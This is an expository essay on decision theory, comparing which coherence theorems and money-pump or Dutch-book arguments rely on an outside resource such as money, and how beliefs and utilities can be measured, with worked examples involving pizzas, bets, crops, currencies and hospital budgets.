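Fixing the utilities in advance gives a test that people can fail. Gilboa and Samuelson (2022) take the possible states of the world and the utilities as given, and ask whether any beliefs can justify all of a person's certainty equivalents at once. A certainty equivalent is the sure outcome that the person values as much as an uncertain option. Suppose utility is simply dollars, and someone values a ticket that pays $100 if it rains at $60 and a ticket that pays $100 if it stays dry at $70. No beliefs justify both values, because the chances of rain and no rain would have to be 60% and 70%, which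 add up to more than 100%. But we can justify both values if we are allowed to choose the utilities afterwards. For example, we could give $0, $60, $70 and $100 utilities of 0, 0.45, 0.55 and 1, and set the chance of rain at 45%. More money is still always better with these utilities.

### Noticing the circle without a resource

The waiter can say that the diner is going round in a circle without referring to money, but he has to decide that she is back where she started. The philosopher James Dreier argued in *Rational Preference* (1996) that behaviour alone can never reveal intransitive preferences, because the options a person faces on different occasions are never exactly the same. The anchovy slice at the end of the round, for example, is older and colder than it was at the start. The waiter can reply that such differences don't matter, which settles which outcomes count as the same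 but not yet what counts as a resource.

He then has to show that she really prefers each topping to the last. If the swaps are free, she may just be indifferent between the toppings. Charging her a cent would test this, but then the argument depends on a resource again. He could also ask her. Dreier suggested asking people whether they were drawing the finer distinctions, and counting them as inconsistent if they weren't. This works for people who answer honestly, but the waiter is then no longer relying on her choices alone.

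Suppose she tells him that she strictly prefers each topping to the one before and that nothing else matters to her. He now knows, without using a resource, that no utility function over toppings fits her preferences, but he still hasn't shown that she has lost anything. Katja Grace, writing for AI Impacts, compares the money pump to air travel. A traveller who flies out and back has paid an airline to return her to where she started, but she isn't worried, because she wanted the trip.

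The diner can't say the same, since she has told the waiter that only the topping matters. But the circle might still leave her worse off in one way. Suppose she chooses by provisionally picking a topping and replacing it whenever she thinks of one she prefers. With cyclic preferences she will never finish, even if nobody offers her a trade. One participant in a discussion of utility functions concluded that the real money in a money pump is thinking time. That may be right, but then thinking time is the resource, and the diner loses by wasting it only if she has some other use for it.

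## Which theorems need a resource, and which do without one?

A money-pump argument needs a resource, such as money, because it has to show that the agent loses something. A theorem that only describes preferences may not need one. Von Neumann and Morgenstern, for example, derive a utility function from an agent's preferences among gambles, without anyone paying for anything. Measuring how much the agent values an outcome still requires some standard of comparison, and the main theorems use different ones.

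### Chance as a yardstick

Von Neumann and Morgenstern start from gambles with known probabilities. The traveller's utility for Bangkok was 3/4 because she found Bangkok exactly as good as a gamble with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. The chance of Cardiff plays the same role as the waiter's money because it comes in small amounts, the amounts add up, and she always wants more of it.

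Independence implies that she always prefers a higher chance of Cardiff. Suppose she compares a 75% chance of Cardiff with a 50% chance, where she gets Amsterdam otherwise. Both gambles include a 50% chance of Cardiff and a 25% chance of Amsterdam. They differ only in the remaining 25%, which goes to Cardiff in the first gamble and Amsterdam in the second. She prefers Cardiff to Amsterdam, so by independence she must prefer the first gamble.

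An observer therefore doesn't have to assume in advance what she likes. If she turned out to prefer Amsterdam to Cardiff, he would measure everything in chances of Amsterdam instead. If he used a resource, he would have to assume that it is good before looking at her choices.

### A prize that is worth the same in any weather

In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage published a theorem that derives the probabilities as well as the utilities. He starts with states of the world, such as rain and no rain, and consequences, such as winning a bottle of wine. An act fixes a consequence for each state, and the agent has preferences among acts. If she prefers an act that wins her the wine if it rains to one that wins it if it doesn't, Savage infers that she thinks rain is more likely.

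Coin tosses can turn such comparisons into numbers. Suppose she would rather bet on rain than on a coin landing heads, but would rather bet on at least one head in two tosses than on rain. Then her probability for rain is between 1/2 and 3/4, and longer runs of tosses can narrow the range further.

The inference fails if the prize is an umbrella. She might prefer to win it if it rains, when she would need it, even if she thinks rain is unlikely. Savage therefore assumes that a consequence has the same value in every state. An observer has to accept this before he can infer her beliefs, just as the waiter has to accept that the diner wants her dollars. But he needn't assume that she likes wine, since he can find out by offering her a choice between wine and nothing. Nobody loses anything in Savage's theorem, as in von Neumann and Morgenstern's.

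The philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker did without prizes. In their theorem, the agent has preferences only among propositions, which we can think of as how much she would welcome the news that each one is true. The value of a proposition is the average value of the different ways it could be true, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose news of rain is worth 0 to her, snow 10, and one or the other 4. Then she must think that, if one of them is coming, there is a 40% chance it is snow, because 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4. The theorem derives both the values and the probabilities from her ranking of propositions. The drawback of doing without prizes is that the same ranking usually fits more than one set of probabilities.

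### Attributes that measure each other

Debreu (1960), in *Topological methods in cardinal utility theory*, and Luce and Tukey in 1964 found a way to measure value that requires neither money nor chance. It is now known as conjoint measurement, and it applies to options that differ in at least two attributes, such as the size of a pizza and the wait for it. Suppose the diner is indifferent between the two pizzas in each of these pairs:

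- 24 cm after 30 minutes, or 20 cm after 20 minutes
- 30 cm after 30 minutes, or 24 cm after 20 minutes

Going from 20 cm to 24 cm makes up for ten more minutes of waiting, and so does going from 24 cm to 30 cm. The two increases are therefore worth the same to her, although one is 4 cm and the other is 6 cm. An observer can mark off more equal steps in size the same way, then use a fixed step in size to mark off equal steps in waiting time. This gives him a number for every size and every wait, and she prefers whichever pizza has the higher total.

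The attributes have to be separable, meaning that the size she prefers can't depend on the wait, nor the wait she prefers on the size. With only two attributes, her preferences must also meet the Thomsen condition. Suppose going from 20 cm to 24 cm makes up for waiting 30 minutes instead of 20, and going from 20 cm to 30 cm makes up for waiting 30 minutes instead of 10. Then going from 24 cm to 30 cm must make up for waiting 20 minutes instead of 10. *Additive Utilities When Some Components Are Solvable And Others Are Not* shows that separability is enough by itself only if at least three attributes can vary finely enough to make up for changes in the others.

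Debreu based his proof on a fact about parallel lines. We can plot size along one axis and waiting time along the other, and draw a curve through each set of pizzas that the diner likes equally. Her values for size and waiting time add up if and only if we can stretch the two axes so that all these curves become parallel straight lines.

The same method can lead to expected utility, which Wakker (1988) lists among its applications in *The Algebraic versus the Topological Approach to Additive Representations*. The two attributes could be what the diner gets if it rains and what she gets if it stays dry, so the stakes in one kind of weather measure the stakes in the other. Her total is an expected utility if the values in both kinds of weather come from one utility function multiplied by different weights, which then serve as probabilities.

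The observer only has to choose the attributes. He doesn't have to assume that large pizzas are good or that waiting is bad. Toppings alone wouldn't be enough, because there would be nothing to trade them against. Preferences can fail the test without being mistaken. For example, a diner who wants a small pizza after a short wait but a large one after a long wait, because waiting makes her hungrier, violates separability.

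### Bets with a certain loss

The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti showed that someone whose betting prices break the laws of probability can be made to lose money for certain. Suppose a woman thinks 60 cents is a fair price both for a $1 ticket on rain and for a $1 ticket on no rain. If a bookmaker sells her both at that price, she pays $1.20 and gets back $1, so she loses 20 cents whether or not it rains.

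If both prices were 40 cents, she would gain by buying the tickets, so the bookmaker buys them from her instead. He pays her 80 cents and collects $1. The argument therefore requires her to take either side of a bet at her own price. Now suppose that it can't both rain and snow, and that her prices are 30 cents for rain, 30 cents for snow and 50 cents for a ticket that pays if it does either. The bookmaker can exploit these prices too, by selling her the first two tickets and buying the third from her. Whatever she wins on the first two, she has to pay out on the third, so she always loses 10 cents.

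As Ramsey remarked, a bettor can make a set of bets that is certain to win money from anyone whose prices violate the laws of probability. Kemeny and Lehman independently proved the converse in 1955, that if a person's prices obey those laws, no finite set of bets at those prices is certain to lose her money. Each bet then has an expected gain of zero according to her own probabilities, so the whole set does too, whereas a set that lost money in every case would have a negative expected gain.

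De Finetti called degrees of belief "coherent" if they are safe from such a loss. The theorem assumes a person who wants dollars and values each one equally, and it constrains only her beliefs, not what she should want. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, she is actually vulnerable only if some suitable good measures what she values.

The philosopher David Christensen tried to make the assumption about money harmless. He imagined simple agents, who care only about money and value every dollar equally. He argued that beliefs which commit these agents to a sure loss are defective, and concluded that the same beliefs are defective in everyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia objects that a simple agent's loss results from its beliefs and desires together, so the same beliefs might be fine in someone with other desires. This objection seems right, so the argument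 still depends on money.

The bookmaker could also take the other side of every bet, which would guarantee the woman a gain of 20 cents. The philosopher Alan Hájek called this a "Czech Book". If a sure loss counts against her prices, it isn't obvious why a sure gain shouldn't count in their favour. Hájek answers by assuming that people accept bets that are better than fair as well as exactly fair ones. Someone with coherent prices would then take the free 20 cents too, so incoherent prices have no advantage.

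### A loss for every state

The statistician Abraham Wald proved a result about loss that doesn't require a bookmaker. In *An Essentially Complete Class of Admissible Decision Functions* (1947), he considered rules for choosing what to do after making an observation. A rule's risk in a state is its expected loss if that state is the true one. Wald showed that, under weak conditions, for any rule there is another that has risk at least as low in every state and minimizes the average risk for some assignment of probabilities to the states.

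We can see how this works in an example adapted from abramdemski (2018), in *Complete Class*. A farmer has to plant one of three crops before she knows whether the summer will be wet or dry. Compared with a perfect harvest, her losses in thousands of dollars are:

| Crop | Wet summer | Dry summer |
|---|---|---|
| Rice | 1 | 10 |
| Millet | 10 | 1 |
| Barley | 9 | 9 |

Neither rice nor millet does better than barley in both kinds of summer. But if she tosses a coin to choose between rice and millet, her expected loss is 5.5 in either kind, so the coin toss dominates barley.

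Barley also fails a second test, because no weighting of the two summers makes it the best choice. If a wet summer has weight w and a dry one has weight 1 − w, the weighted loss is 10 − 9w for rice and 1 + 9w for millet. These add up to 11, so the smaller is never more than 5.5, while barley's weighted loss is always 9. Rice passes the test if w is more than 1/2. As Rougier (2017) warns in *Statistical Decision Theory*, this doesn't mean that rice is better than barley in every state, and it is worse in a dry summer.

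The complete class theorem connects the two tests by showing that every undominated rule minimizes some weighted sum of losses. For two states, the proof represents each rule as a point (x, y), where x is its expected loss in the first state and y is its expected loss in the second. She can reach any point on the line segment between two rules by choosing between them at random, so the points she can reach form a convex region.

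Now take an undominated rule at point P. Any other point that is no higher than P and no further to the right would dominate it, so the region contains no such point. We can then draw a straight line through P that has the region on or above it and every point below and to the left of P on or below it. (This is where the proof uses the supporting-hyperplane theorem, which does the same for more than two states.) The line has the equation

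w₁x + w₂y = c.

Neither weight can be negative, because the line would then slope upwards and cut through the points below and to the left of P. We can scale the weights to add up to 1. Every point in the region has a weighted loss of at least c, and P's is exactly c, so P minimizes the weighted loss.

Conversely, if a rule minimizes a weighted sum of the losses in the two states, and both weights are positive, then no other rule dominates it. A dominating rule would have a smaller loss in one state and no larger loss in the other, so its weighted sum would be below the minimum.

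Rougier's version of the theorem gives every undominated rule positive weights. This holds if the farmer mixes a finite number of rules, but a commenter on abramdemski's essay found an exception when there are infinitely many rules. A forecaster announces a probability p that a coin will land heads, and loses (1 − p)² if it does and p² if it doesn't. Announcing 0 is undominated, because any other number loses more on tails. But it minimizes the weighted loss only if heads has a weight of zero.

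The weights need not represent the farmer's beliefs, even though they look like probabilities. Some weights would fit her choice even if she had planted rice because her mother did. As abramdemski points out, we could also replace the two states with two people and treat the losses as theirs. The weights would then measure how much each person's interests count.

The theorem does need the table of losses, and the losses must be in units that the farmer is willing to average. If a loss of $10,000 would ruin her, a coin toss between losing $1,000 and losing $10,000 may be worse for her than a certain loss of $9,000, and barley may be the sensible crop. The losses must also include everything she cares about. Rougier notes that it makes sense to reject a dominated rule only if other things, such as the effort of computing it, are equal.

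It is easy to choose the wrong loss. Netflix ran a contest to predict how customers would rate films, and scored entries by their squared errors. Rougier argues that squared error wasn't what mattered to the company, because it would recommend only films it expected a customer to give the top rating. Its main loss would come from recommending a film that disappointed, rather than from mistaking a two-star film for a three-star one.

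Abramdemski suggests deriving the losses by applying von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem separately within each state. Treating the coin tosses as part of the world would avoid assuming their probabilities. The essay only sketches this argument, but if it works, the farmer's own preferences within each state would replace the outside good. Abramdemski also prefers the complete class theorem to Dutch books and money pumps because it applies to decisions people really face. For example, the farmer who plants barley does worse than she could have, even if nobody is trying to exploit her.

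### Accuracy in place of money

The philosopher James Joyce argued in 1998 that beliefs which violate the laws of probability are faulty even if nobody bets on them. Inaccuracy takes the place of money in his argument.

Suppose someone believes to degree 0.6 that it will rain and to degree 0.6 that it won't. One way to score inaccuracy is to count a true statement as 1 and a false one as 0, square the gap between each belief and the truth, and add the squares. The score is then 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52 whether or not it rains. Beliefs of 0.5 and 0.5 would always score 0.5, so they are more accurate whatever the weather. With this measure, beliefs that violate the laws of probability always have an alternative that is more accurate in every case, and beliefs that obey those laws never do.

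But the result depends on the measure. If we add the gaps without squaring them, both pairs of beliefs score 1 whether or not it rains, and no pair of beliefs dominates another. If r is the belief in rain and d is the belief in dry weather, the score is (1 − r) + d if it rains and r + (1 − d) if it doesn't. These add up to 2, so improving one score makes the other worse. An accuracy argument therefore needs a reason for squaring the gaps, or for using some other measure with the same effect, just as a money pump needs a reason for counting dollars.

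Inaccuracy resembles a resource in some ways, since we assume in advance that less of it is better and we add it up across beliefs. But the diner can't trade it for a pizza, so we can't use it to measure how much the diner wants one.

The table compares the theorems.

| Theorem | Starting point | Yardstick | Conclusion | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann and Morgenstern | Preferences among gambles with known probabilities | Chance of a better outcome | Utilities | None |
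| Savage | Preferences among acts | A prize worth the same in every state | Probabilities and utilities | None |
| Bolker and Jeffrey | Preferences among propositions | The propositions themselves | Probabilities and values, usually not unique | None |
| Debreu; Luce and Tukey | Preferences among options with separable attributes | Each attribute measures the others | Values that add up | None |
| De Finetti's Dutch book | Prices for bets | Money | Safe prices obey the laws of probability | Money, whatever happens |
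| Wald's complete class | A loss for each action in each state | The loss itself | Undominated rules minimize a weighted sum of losses | An avoidable loss in at least one state |
| Joyce's accuracy argument | Degrees of belief and a measure of inaccuracy | Inaccuracy | Undominated beliefs obey the laws of probability | Accuracy, whatever happens |

### Which of them are coherence theorems?

In his comments on *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, Wentworth wrote that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem isn't the main coherence theorem, and perhaps isn't one at all. He named the complete class theorem and Savage's theorem as better examples. He described both as showing that a system either acts like an expected utility maximizer under some probabilities or wastes resources. He also stressed that both derive the agent's probabilities, which von Neumann and Morgenstern assume.

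Wald's theorem fits this description if we count the loss in each state as a resource. Savage's theorem doesn't, because it derives probabilities without anyone wasting anything. Wentworth also gave a counterexample to the general claim. An idealized financial market wastes nothing, yet often no single expected utility maximizer behaves as it does. He blamed the theorems' hidden assumption that the system has no internal state affecting its choices.

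*There are no coherence theorems* (Elliott Thornley, 2023) reviews the theorems that others had cited to show that agents which don't maximize expected utility are liable to pursue dominated strategies. None of them shows this. The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern, Savage, and Bolker and Jeffrey don't involve dominated strategies. The Dutch book theorem does involve a sure loss, but it constrains only beliefs.

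Wald's theorem comes closest, but Thornley points out that it applies only to agents whose preferences are already complete and transitive. The farmer's table of losses, for example, ranks all three crops in each kind of summer. If she couldn't compare some of the harvests, she couldn't make this table, and the theorem wouldn't apply to her.

Shah replied that every theorem has assumptions, and gave a simple theorem that follows from the result about prices around a loop. If an agent that can't be pumped would pay to go from one situation to a second and from the second to a third, it must demand payment to go back to the first. Thornley accepted the proof but didn't count the result as a coherence theorem, because it rules out cycles without showing that the agent maximizes expected utility. The theorem assumes money, and Shah acknowledged that it also assumes completeness, since the agent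 has a price for every move.

By the end, Shah and Thornley agreed about what the theorems prove. Shah thought a description in ordinary English could reasonably leave out some of the assumptions, but Thornley thought completeness was too important to omit, partly because he believes an agent can avoid dominated strategies without complete preferences.

Thornley is right that none of the cited theorems proves the claim he was looking for. But Wentworth can still reasonably call Wald's theorem a coherence theorem, because it connects avoidable loss with expected utility. Wentworth's reading depends on letting a theorem assume a resource or a table of losses, and Thornley's depends on ruling out theorems that assume complete preferences.

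In a later online discussion, one participant tried to fill the gap by combining Wald's theorem with two money pumps, one for transitivity and one for completeness. Thornley rejects the completeness pump. Even if both pumps worked, the agent in the transitivity pump would pay a penny for each swap, so the combined argument would again have to assume that the agent wants to keep its pennies.

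## Does it matter which resource is chosen?

A waiter or bookmaker who wants to show that someone loses money only needs her to prefer more money to less. If he also wants to measure her beliefs from her bets, it matters how much each dollar is worth to her and when.

Suppose a woman has $100 and values money logarithmically, so each doubling is worth the same to her. A bookmaker offers her a ticket that pays $100 if a fair coin lands heads. At a price of p dollars, she will accept if

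½ ln(200 − p) + ½ ln(100 − p) ≥ ln 100,

which means she will pay at most $38.20. If he asks her to sell him the same ticket, she will want at least $61.80. A bookmaker who assumed that every dollar is worth the same to her would conclude from the first price that she thinks heads is 38% likely, and from the second that she thinks it is 62% likely. She actually thinks it is 50% likely.

### Measuring beliefs when dollars differ in value

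Ramsey solved this by measuring the value of money before measuring beliefs. He started with an "ethically neutral" proposition, meaning one that the agent doesn't care about for its own sake. The result of a coin toss usually qualifies. Suppose the woman prefers one prize to another, but doesn't mind whether she gets the better prize on heads and the worse on tails or the reverse. Then she thinks heads and tails are equally likely.

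We can now use the coin to compare gaps in value. The woman is indifferent between $100 for certain and a coin toss for $300 or nothing, so going from nothing to $100 is worth as much to her as going from $100 to $300. We can assign utilities of 0, 1 and 2 to winnings of $0, $100 and $300. If she is also indifferent between $100 for certain and $300 if it rains, she must think there is a 1/2 chance of rain, because half of 2 is 1. If we had used dollars instead of utilities, we would have concluded that she thinks the chance is 1/3.

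De Finetti kept money as the measure but made the stakes small. If the ticket pays $1 instead of $100, the woman will pay up to 49.9 cents for it, which is very close to her real belief. This works because a smooth utility curve is almost straight over a small enough range of money.

In *Arbitrage, Rationality, and Equilibrium* (1991), Nau and McCardle define a gamble as acceptable to an agent if she would take any small multiple of it that an opponent chose. They also assume that if she accepts each of two gambles, she accepts both together. The economist Menahem Yaari had argued in 1985 that people can avoid Dutch books only if they value every dollar equally. Nau and McCardle reply that people only have to appear to do so when the stakes are small, so someone can accept fair bets of a few cents and still refuse to bet her house.

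They add that her preferences must be smooth. Suppose she needs exactly $100 for tonight's rent and has no other use for money. If she lost even a cent, she would lose the room, and winning a cent wouldn't help her. So she will refuse to bet on either side of the coin, however small the stakes.

In 1961 the statistician Cedric Smith replaced money with chances of winning a prize in bets whose odds were meant to show how strongly people held their beliefs. He imagined an umpire who hides a small diamond at random in a kilogram of beeswax and divides the wax between two players, who bet with it. After they settle their bets, the umpire melts the wax to find the diamond, which goes to the player whose share contained it. Each gram therefore gives its holder a 1/1000 chance of winning the diamond.

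Suppose the woman holds h grams and thinks the chance of rain is r. If she pays y grams for a ticket that pays 100 grams if it rains, her chance of winning the diamond becomes

[r(h − y + 100) + (1 − r)(h − y)] / 1000 = (h − y + 100r) / 1000.

This is better than her original chance of h/1000 whenever y is less than 100r. If she thinks there is a 50% chance of rain, she will therefore trade up to 50 grams of wax for the bet, however much wax she has. The same holds for large bets. It doesn't matter how she values money, because the only prize is the diamond.

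Smith also allowed people's beliefs to be vague, so that their odds fix only an interval of probabilities. The wax can help an observer distinguish vague beliefs from caution about money. The woman's buying and selling prices for the $100 ticket were far apart because of how she values money, so the gap would disappear if she bet in wax instead. If she were unsure how likely rain was, a gap would remain even in wax.

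The wax meets both of Wentworth's conditions for a measuring stick, since more of it is better and the amounts add up. But this holds only if the agent cares about her overall chance of getting the diamond and not about how that chance arises, which may not be true of someone with the Allais preferences. Smith's currency can therefore help measure the beliefs of someone who already maximizes expected utility, but it can't be part of an argument that she should maximize it.

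### The same bets in dollars and yen

All three methods assume that a prize is worth the same to the agent whether or not the event happens, unless the observer counts the event as part of the prize, as Ramsey did. In *State-Dependent Utilities* (1990), Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane showed that an agent's bets may not reveal which prize is worth the same either way, and that the probabilities inferred from those bets depend on which prize the observer chooses.

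Suppose a trader thinks a dollar will be worth either 100 yen (state 1) or 125 yen (state 2) next month. She is indifferent between a ticket that pays $1 in state 1 and a ticket that pays $1 in state 2. If a dollar is worth the same to her in both states, her probability for state 1 must be 1/2.

But the first ticket is also a ticket for 100 yen in state 1, and the second is a ticket for 125 yen in state 2. Suppose that a yen is worth the same to her in both states, and let q be her probability for state 1. Since she is indifferent between the tickets,

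100q = 125(1 − q),

which gives q = 5/9.

If she pays for her tickets next month, in the same currency as the prize, she will pay up to 50 cents for the ticket that pays $1 in state 1 and up to about 55.6 yen for a ticket that pays 100 yen in state 1. Each set of prices obeys the laws of probability. Asking her to bet more often won't show which set reflects her beliefs, because she makes the same choices on either interpretation.

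Her choices fit any probability q of state 1 strictly between 0 and 1, if a dollar is worth 1/q to her in state 1 and 1/(1 − q) in state 2. Each value times its probability is then 1, so she is indifferent between the tickets. Choosing a numeraire, the good in whose units we express all other values, amounts to choosing one of these probabilities if we assume that the numeraire's value is the same in both states.

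Smith's wax doesn't solve this problem. If the trader plans to sell the diamond, she may care whether it will fetch a fixed number of dollars or a fixed number of yen. Even if she plans to wear it, an observer has to assume she will enjoy it equally in both states.

The choice of currency doesn't affect whether a set of bets is a Dutch book, meaning that it guarantees a loss. Suppose a dollar is worth 100 yen in state 1 and 125 yen in state 2. An agent who is certain to lose 20 cents to a bookmaker then loses 20 yen in state 1 and 25 yen in state 2. A sure loss in dollars is therefore also a sure loss in yen, or in any other currency with a positive exchange rate in each state. However, the probabilities that we infer from safe prices do depend on the currency.

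The probabilities and the values must come from the same currency. Suppose someone offers the trader a bet that loses $1 in state 1 and wins 90 cents in state 2. She will refuse it, because a dollar matters equally to her in either state. In yen, the bet loses 100 in state 1 and wins 112.5 in state 2. An observer who applied the dollar probability of 1/2 to these yen amounts would calculate an average gain of 6.25 yen and predict that she would accept. With the yen probability of 5/9 for state 1, he would calculate an average loss of about 5.6 yen and correctly predict that she would refuse.

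### What bets can reveal

Nau and McCardle accept that bets alone can't separate beliefs from values. If p(s) is the agent's probability for state s and m(s) is her marginal value of money in that state, meaning how much one more dollar is worth to her there, then her betting prices reveal

π(s) = p(s)m(s) / [the sum of p(t)m(t) over all states t].

Economists call π a risk-neutral probability, because someone who valued every dollar equally would need this probability to bet as she does. Suppose a homeowner thinks there is a 1% chance that her house will burn down this year, and a dollar would be worth five times as much to her after a fire. Her risk-neutral probability for a fire is

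(0.01 × 5) / (0.01 × 5 + 0.99 × 1) ≈ 0.048.

She will pay up to 4.8 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if there is a fire. Someone who thinks the chance of a fire is 4.8% and values a dollar equally in either case will pay the same amount, so a bookmaker who knows only their prices can't tell them apart.

The problem is worst for the events people know or care about most. As Nau and McCardle report, Joseph Kadane and Robert Winkler pointed out in 1988 that people often have a large stake in the events we want their opinion on. Kadane and Winkler also found that a market can hide what its members believe. Suppose two neighbours disagree about the chance of rain and can freely trade tickets that pay out if it rains. The one who thinks rain is more likely will buy tickets from the other. She will then be richer if it rains, so an extra dollar will be worth less to her in that case. They will stop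 trading when another ticket is worth the same to both, even if they still disagree about the chance of rain. Kadane and Winkler called this result "startling and unreasonable".

Nau and McCardle think money is indispensable for attaching credible numbers to beliefs and values, because people know how to name prices and have to back them up. *Arbitrage and Rational Decisions* (Nau 2025) argues that economic behaviour generally doesn't reveal pure beliefs, and that this needn't matter. It needn't matter because, as *Coherent decision analysis with inseparable probabilities and utilities* (Nau 1995) explains, an agent's bets still contain enough information to find the decision that is best for the agent.

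For example, suppose the homeowner can buy a $3 fireproof folder that would save $100 worth of papers in a fire. At 4.8 cents per dollar, this protection is worth $4.80 to her, so she should buy it. If we used only her belief that the chance of a fire is 1%, we would value the protection at $1 and wrongly advise her not to buy it. We don't need to know whether the 4.8 cents comes from fear of a fire or from needing money afterwards.

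Nau's answer works well for predicting her choices or giving her advice. It is less helpful to a neighbour who wants to know how likely a fire is. He would be misled if he took 4.8% as her estimate, because it is almost five times the probability she gives to a fire. We also can't infer a unique set of probabilities and a unique utility function from her prices unless we assume which good keeps its value.

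### One price for a life

So far we have measured one good at a time, even when we could choose between two currencies. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* uses several goods at once to show where exchange rates between them might come from. It starts with a 2000 experiment about Robert, a hospital administrator who could spend $1,000,000 on a liver transplant for a five-year-old boy or on other hospital needs. Most subjects were angry at Robert for even considering the question.

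*Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* points out that the other uses of the money save lives too. Suppose Robert could spend $10,000 on teaching nurses better hygiene, which would save 100 lives. If he buys the transplant and turns down the training, he wastes resources, counting both lives and dollars as goods, because funding the training instead would save 99 more lives and leave $990,000 over. The essay argues that to avoid such waste, he has to act as if he put the same dollar value on a life throughout the hospital.

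The essay assumes that Robert cares only about saving lives and that his budget is limited. He needn't care about money for its own sake, because any dollar he spends in one place can't be used to save lives elsewhere.

Suppose he has $100 million to divide between two programmes. If he spends x million on the first and y million on the second, they save 10√x and 20√y lives. Splitting the money equally saves

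10√50 + 20√50 ≈ 212.1 lives.

To see whether he can do better, consider moving a little money from one programme to the other. The next million saves about 5/√x lives in the first programme and 10/√y in the second (these are the derivatives of 10√x and 20√y). With $50 million in each, that is about 0.7 lives in the first and 1.4 in the second, so he should move money to the second. He can stop when the rates are equal:

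5/√x = 10/√y.

This gives y = 4x. Since x and y add up to 100, he should spend $20 million on the first programme and $80 million on the second, which saves

10√20 + 20√80 ≈ 223.6 lives.

At this split, another $1 million saves about 1.118 lives in either programme. This rate is the shadow price of money, the gain in the objective from one more unit of a limited resource. Its reciprocal is a price of about $894,000 per life.

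The shadow price is the same however Robert divides a small increase in his budget. Call the rate at the best split λ. If he spends a fraction a of the extra money on the first programme and 1 − a on the second, the number of extra lives per million is

aλ + (1 − a)λ = λ.

We can check this by giving him $101 million. The best split then saves about 224.7 lives, 1.1 more than before. Someone running only one programme could use the shadow price to decide when to stop spending, without knowing anything about the other programme.

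Robert doesn't care about money at all, so his price for a life doesn't measure how much he cares about lives compared with money. If his budget rose to $400 million, he would spend $80 million on the first programme and $320 million on the second. Another million would then save only half as many lives as it does now, so his price for a life would double to about $1.8 million, even though his values hadn't changed.

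### When no single price fits

The calculation assumes that Robert can move money between programmes in small amounts. According to the essay, the result is less exact when the options are large. He may have to turn down a very good programme because it costs more than his whole budget, or spend his last $4 million on saving 8 lives because he can't afford a $5 million option that would save 15. A range of prices may also fit his choices. If he accepts every option below $500,000 per life, rejects every option above $600,000, and has none in between, we could say his price is $510,000 or $590,000.

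But large options can also leave no price that fits at all. Suppose Robert has $10 million and three options, each of which he must take whole or not at all:

| Option | Cost | Lives saved | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $6 million | 12 | $500,000 |
| B | $5 million | 9 | about $556,000 |
| C | $5 million | 9 | about $556,000 |

He can afford either A alone or B and C together. B and C save 18 lives, so he should choose them, even though A costs less per life. No single price per life is consistent with paying $556,000 each for some lives and refusing to pay $500,000 each for others. Yet he hasn't wasted anything, so avoiding waste requires a single price only if the options are small enough or he can fund part of an option.

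### Which lives count as the same good?

In the first example, Robert's equal split of the money wasted about 11 lives only if we count everyone's life as the same good. If we count the patients in the two programmes separately, no split of the full budget is wasteful, because moving money to one programme always means saving fewer patients in the other. The equal split is then consistent with valuing each patient in the first programme twice as much as each patient in the second.

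The best split also changes if we count years of life. Suppose each patient saved by the first programme is a child who will live another 60 years, and each patient saved by the second is an old person who will live another 10. The programmes then save 600√x and 200√y years of life, and the best split is $90 million for the children and $10 million for the old people.

| Spending on the two programmes | Lives saved | Years of life saved |
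|---|---|---|
| $20 million and $80 million | 223.6 | 4,472 |
| $50 million and $50 million | 212.1 | 5,657 |
| $90 million and $10 million | 158.1 | 6,325 |

An observer who counts lives will think the last administrator let 65 people die for nothing, while one who counts years will think the first wasted more than 1,800 years of life. Neither can prove the other wrong by pointing to waste, because they disagree about what an administrator should be trying to save.

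Both observers would still recognize some mistakes. For example, Robert might trade lives the way Alice traded fruit, moving $100,000 from saving 8 old people to saving 2 children, and elsewhere twice moving money from saving 1 child to saving 2 old people. If he had left all the money where it was, he would have saved the same number of children and 4 more old people.

*Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* makes the same argument for any number of groups of patients. Either Robert acts as if he had consistent relative values for the groups, or he could rearrange his spending to save more people in some group without saving fewer in another. The complete class theorem works in much the same way, with states of the world in place of groups. It also requires a range of options without gaps, which the farmer gets by tossing coins.

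The more goods we count separately, the harder it is to show that Robert has wasted anything. If the treatments are in different towns and he also cares about how many people each town loses, then saving 4 more old people may mean that one town loses more people.

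## Can the agent's own preferences replace the resource?

Which administrators an observer considers wasteful depends on whether the observer counts lives or years of life. Philosophers avoid choosing which good to count by defining loss in terms of the agent's own preferences. In their version of the money pump, the agent ends up with A−, a version of A that it likes less, when it could have kept A.

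### A pump that charges in bites

The diner with cyclic preferences likes an anchovy slice better whole than with a small bite missing, so the waiter can charge her a bite instead of a dollar in the pump where she pays at the first offer. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, introduced that pump, and with bites its three offers look like this:

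| Offer | If she accepts | If she refuses |
|---|---|---|
| First | Anchovy with a bite missing, and no more offers | She gets the second offer |
| Second | Mushroom, and no more offers | She gets the third offer |
| Third | Pepperoni | She keeps the whole anchovy slice |

The agent prefers pepperoni to anchovy, mushroom to pepperoni, and anchovy to mushroom. Gustafsson proves that she must accept the first offer, without assuming that she would still choose well after making a mistake.

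Suppose she could reach the third offer without making a mistake. She would take pepperoni there, so at the second offer she would be choosing between mushroom and pepperoni, and refusing mushroom would be a mistake. Reaching the third offer requires that refusal, so she can't reach it without a mistake. Now suppose she could reach the second offer without a mistake. She would have to accept mushroom there, so at the first offer she would be choosing between bitten anchovy and mushroom. She prefers bitten anchovy, so refusing it would have been a mistake. She must therefore accept the first offer, and she ends up with a bitten slice when three refusals would have kept it whole.

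The bite has to be small enough that she still prefers the bitten anchovy slice to mushroom. It doesn't matter how the bitten slice compares with pepperoni, because she never has to choose between those two. Gustafsson assumes, as in his other pumps, that some bite is small enough and that she considers only what she can still get.

Gustafsson counts the diner as exploited only if she ends up with a soured version of what she would have had by refusing every offer. He doesn't treat every missed gain as a sign of irrationality, because she can miss one even when her preferences are reasonable. Suppose someone offers her a dollar, then another, and so on without end, but if she never stops, she has to return all the money and pay a dollar. Wherever she stops, she could have had more by stopping later, yet there is nothing wrong with preferring more money to less.

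### What a bite can't measure

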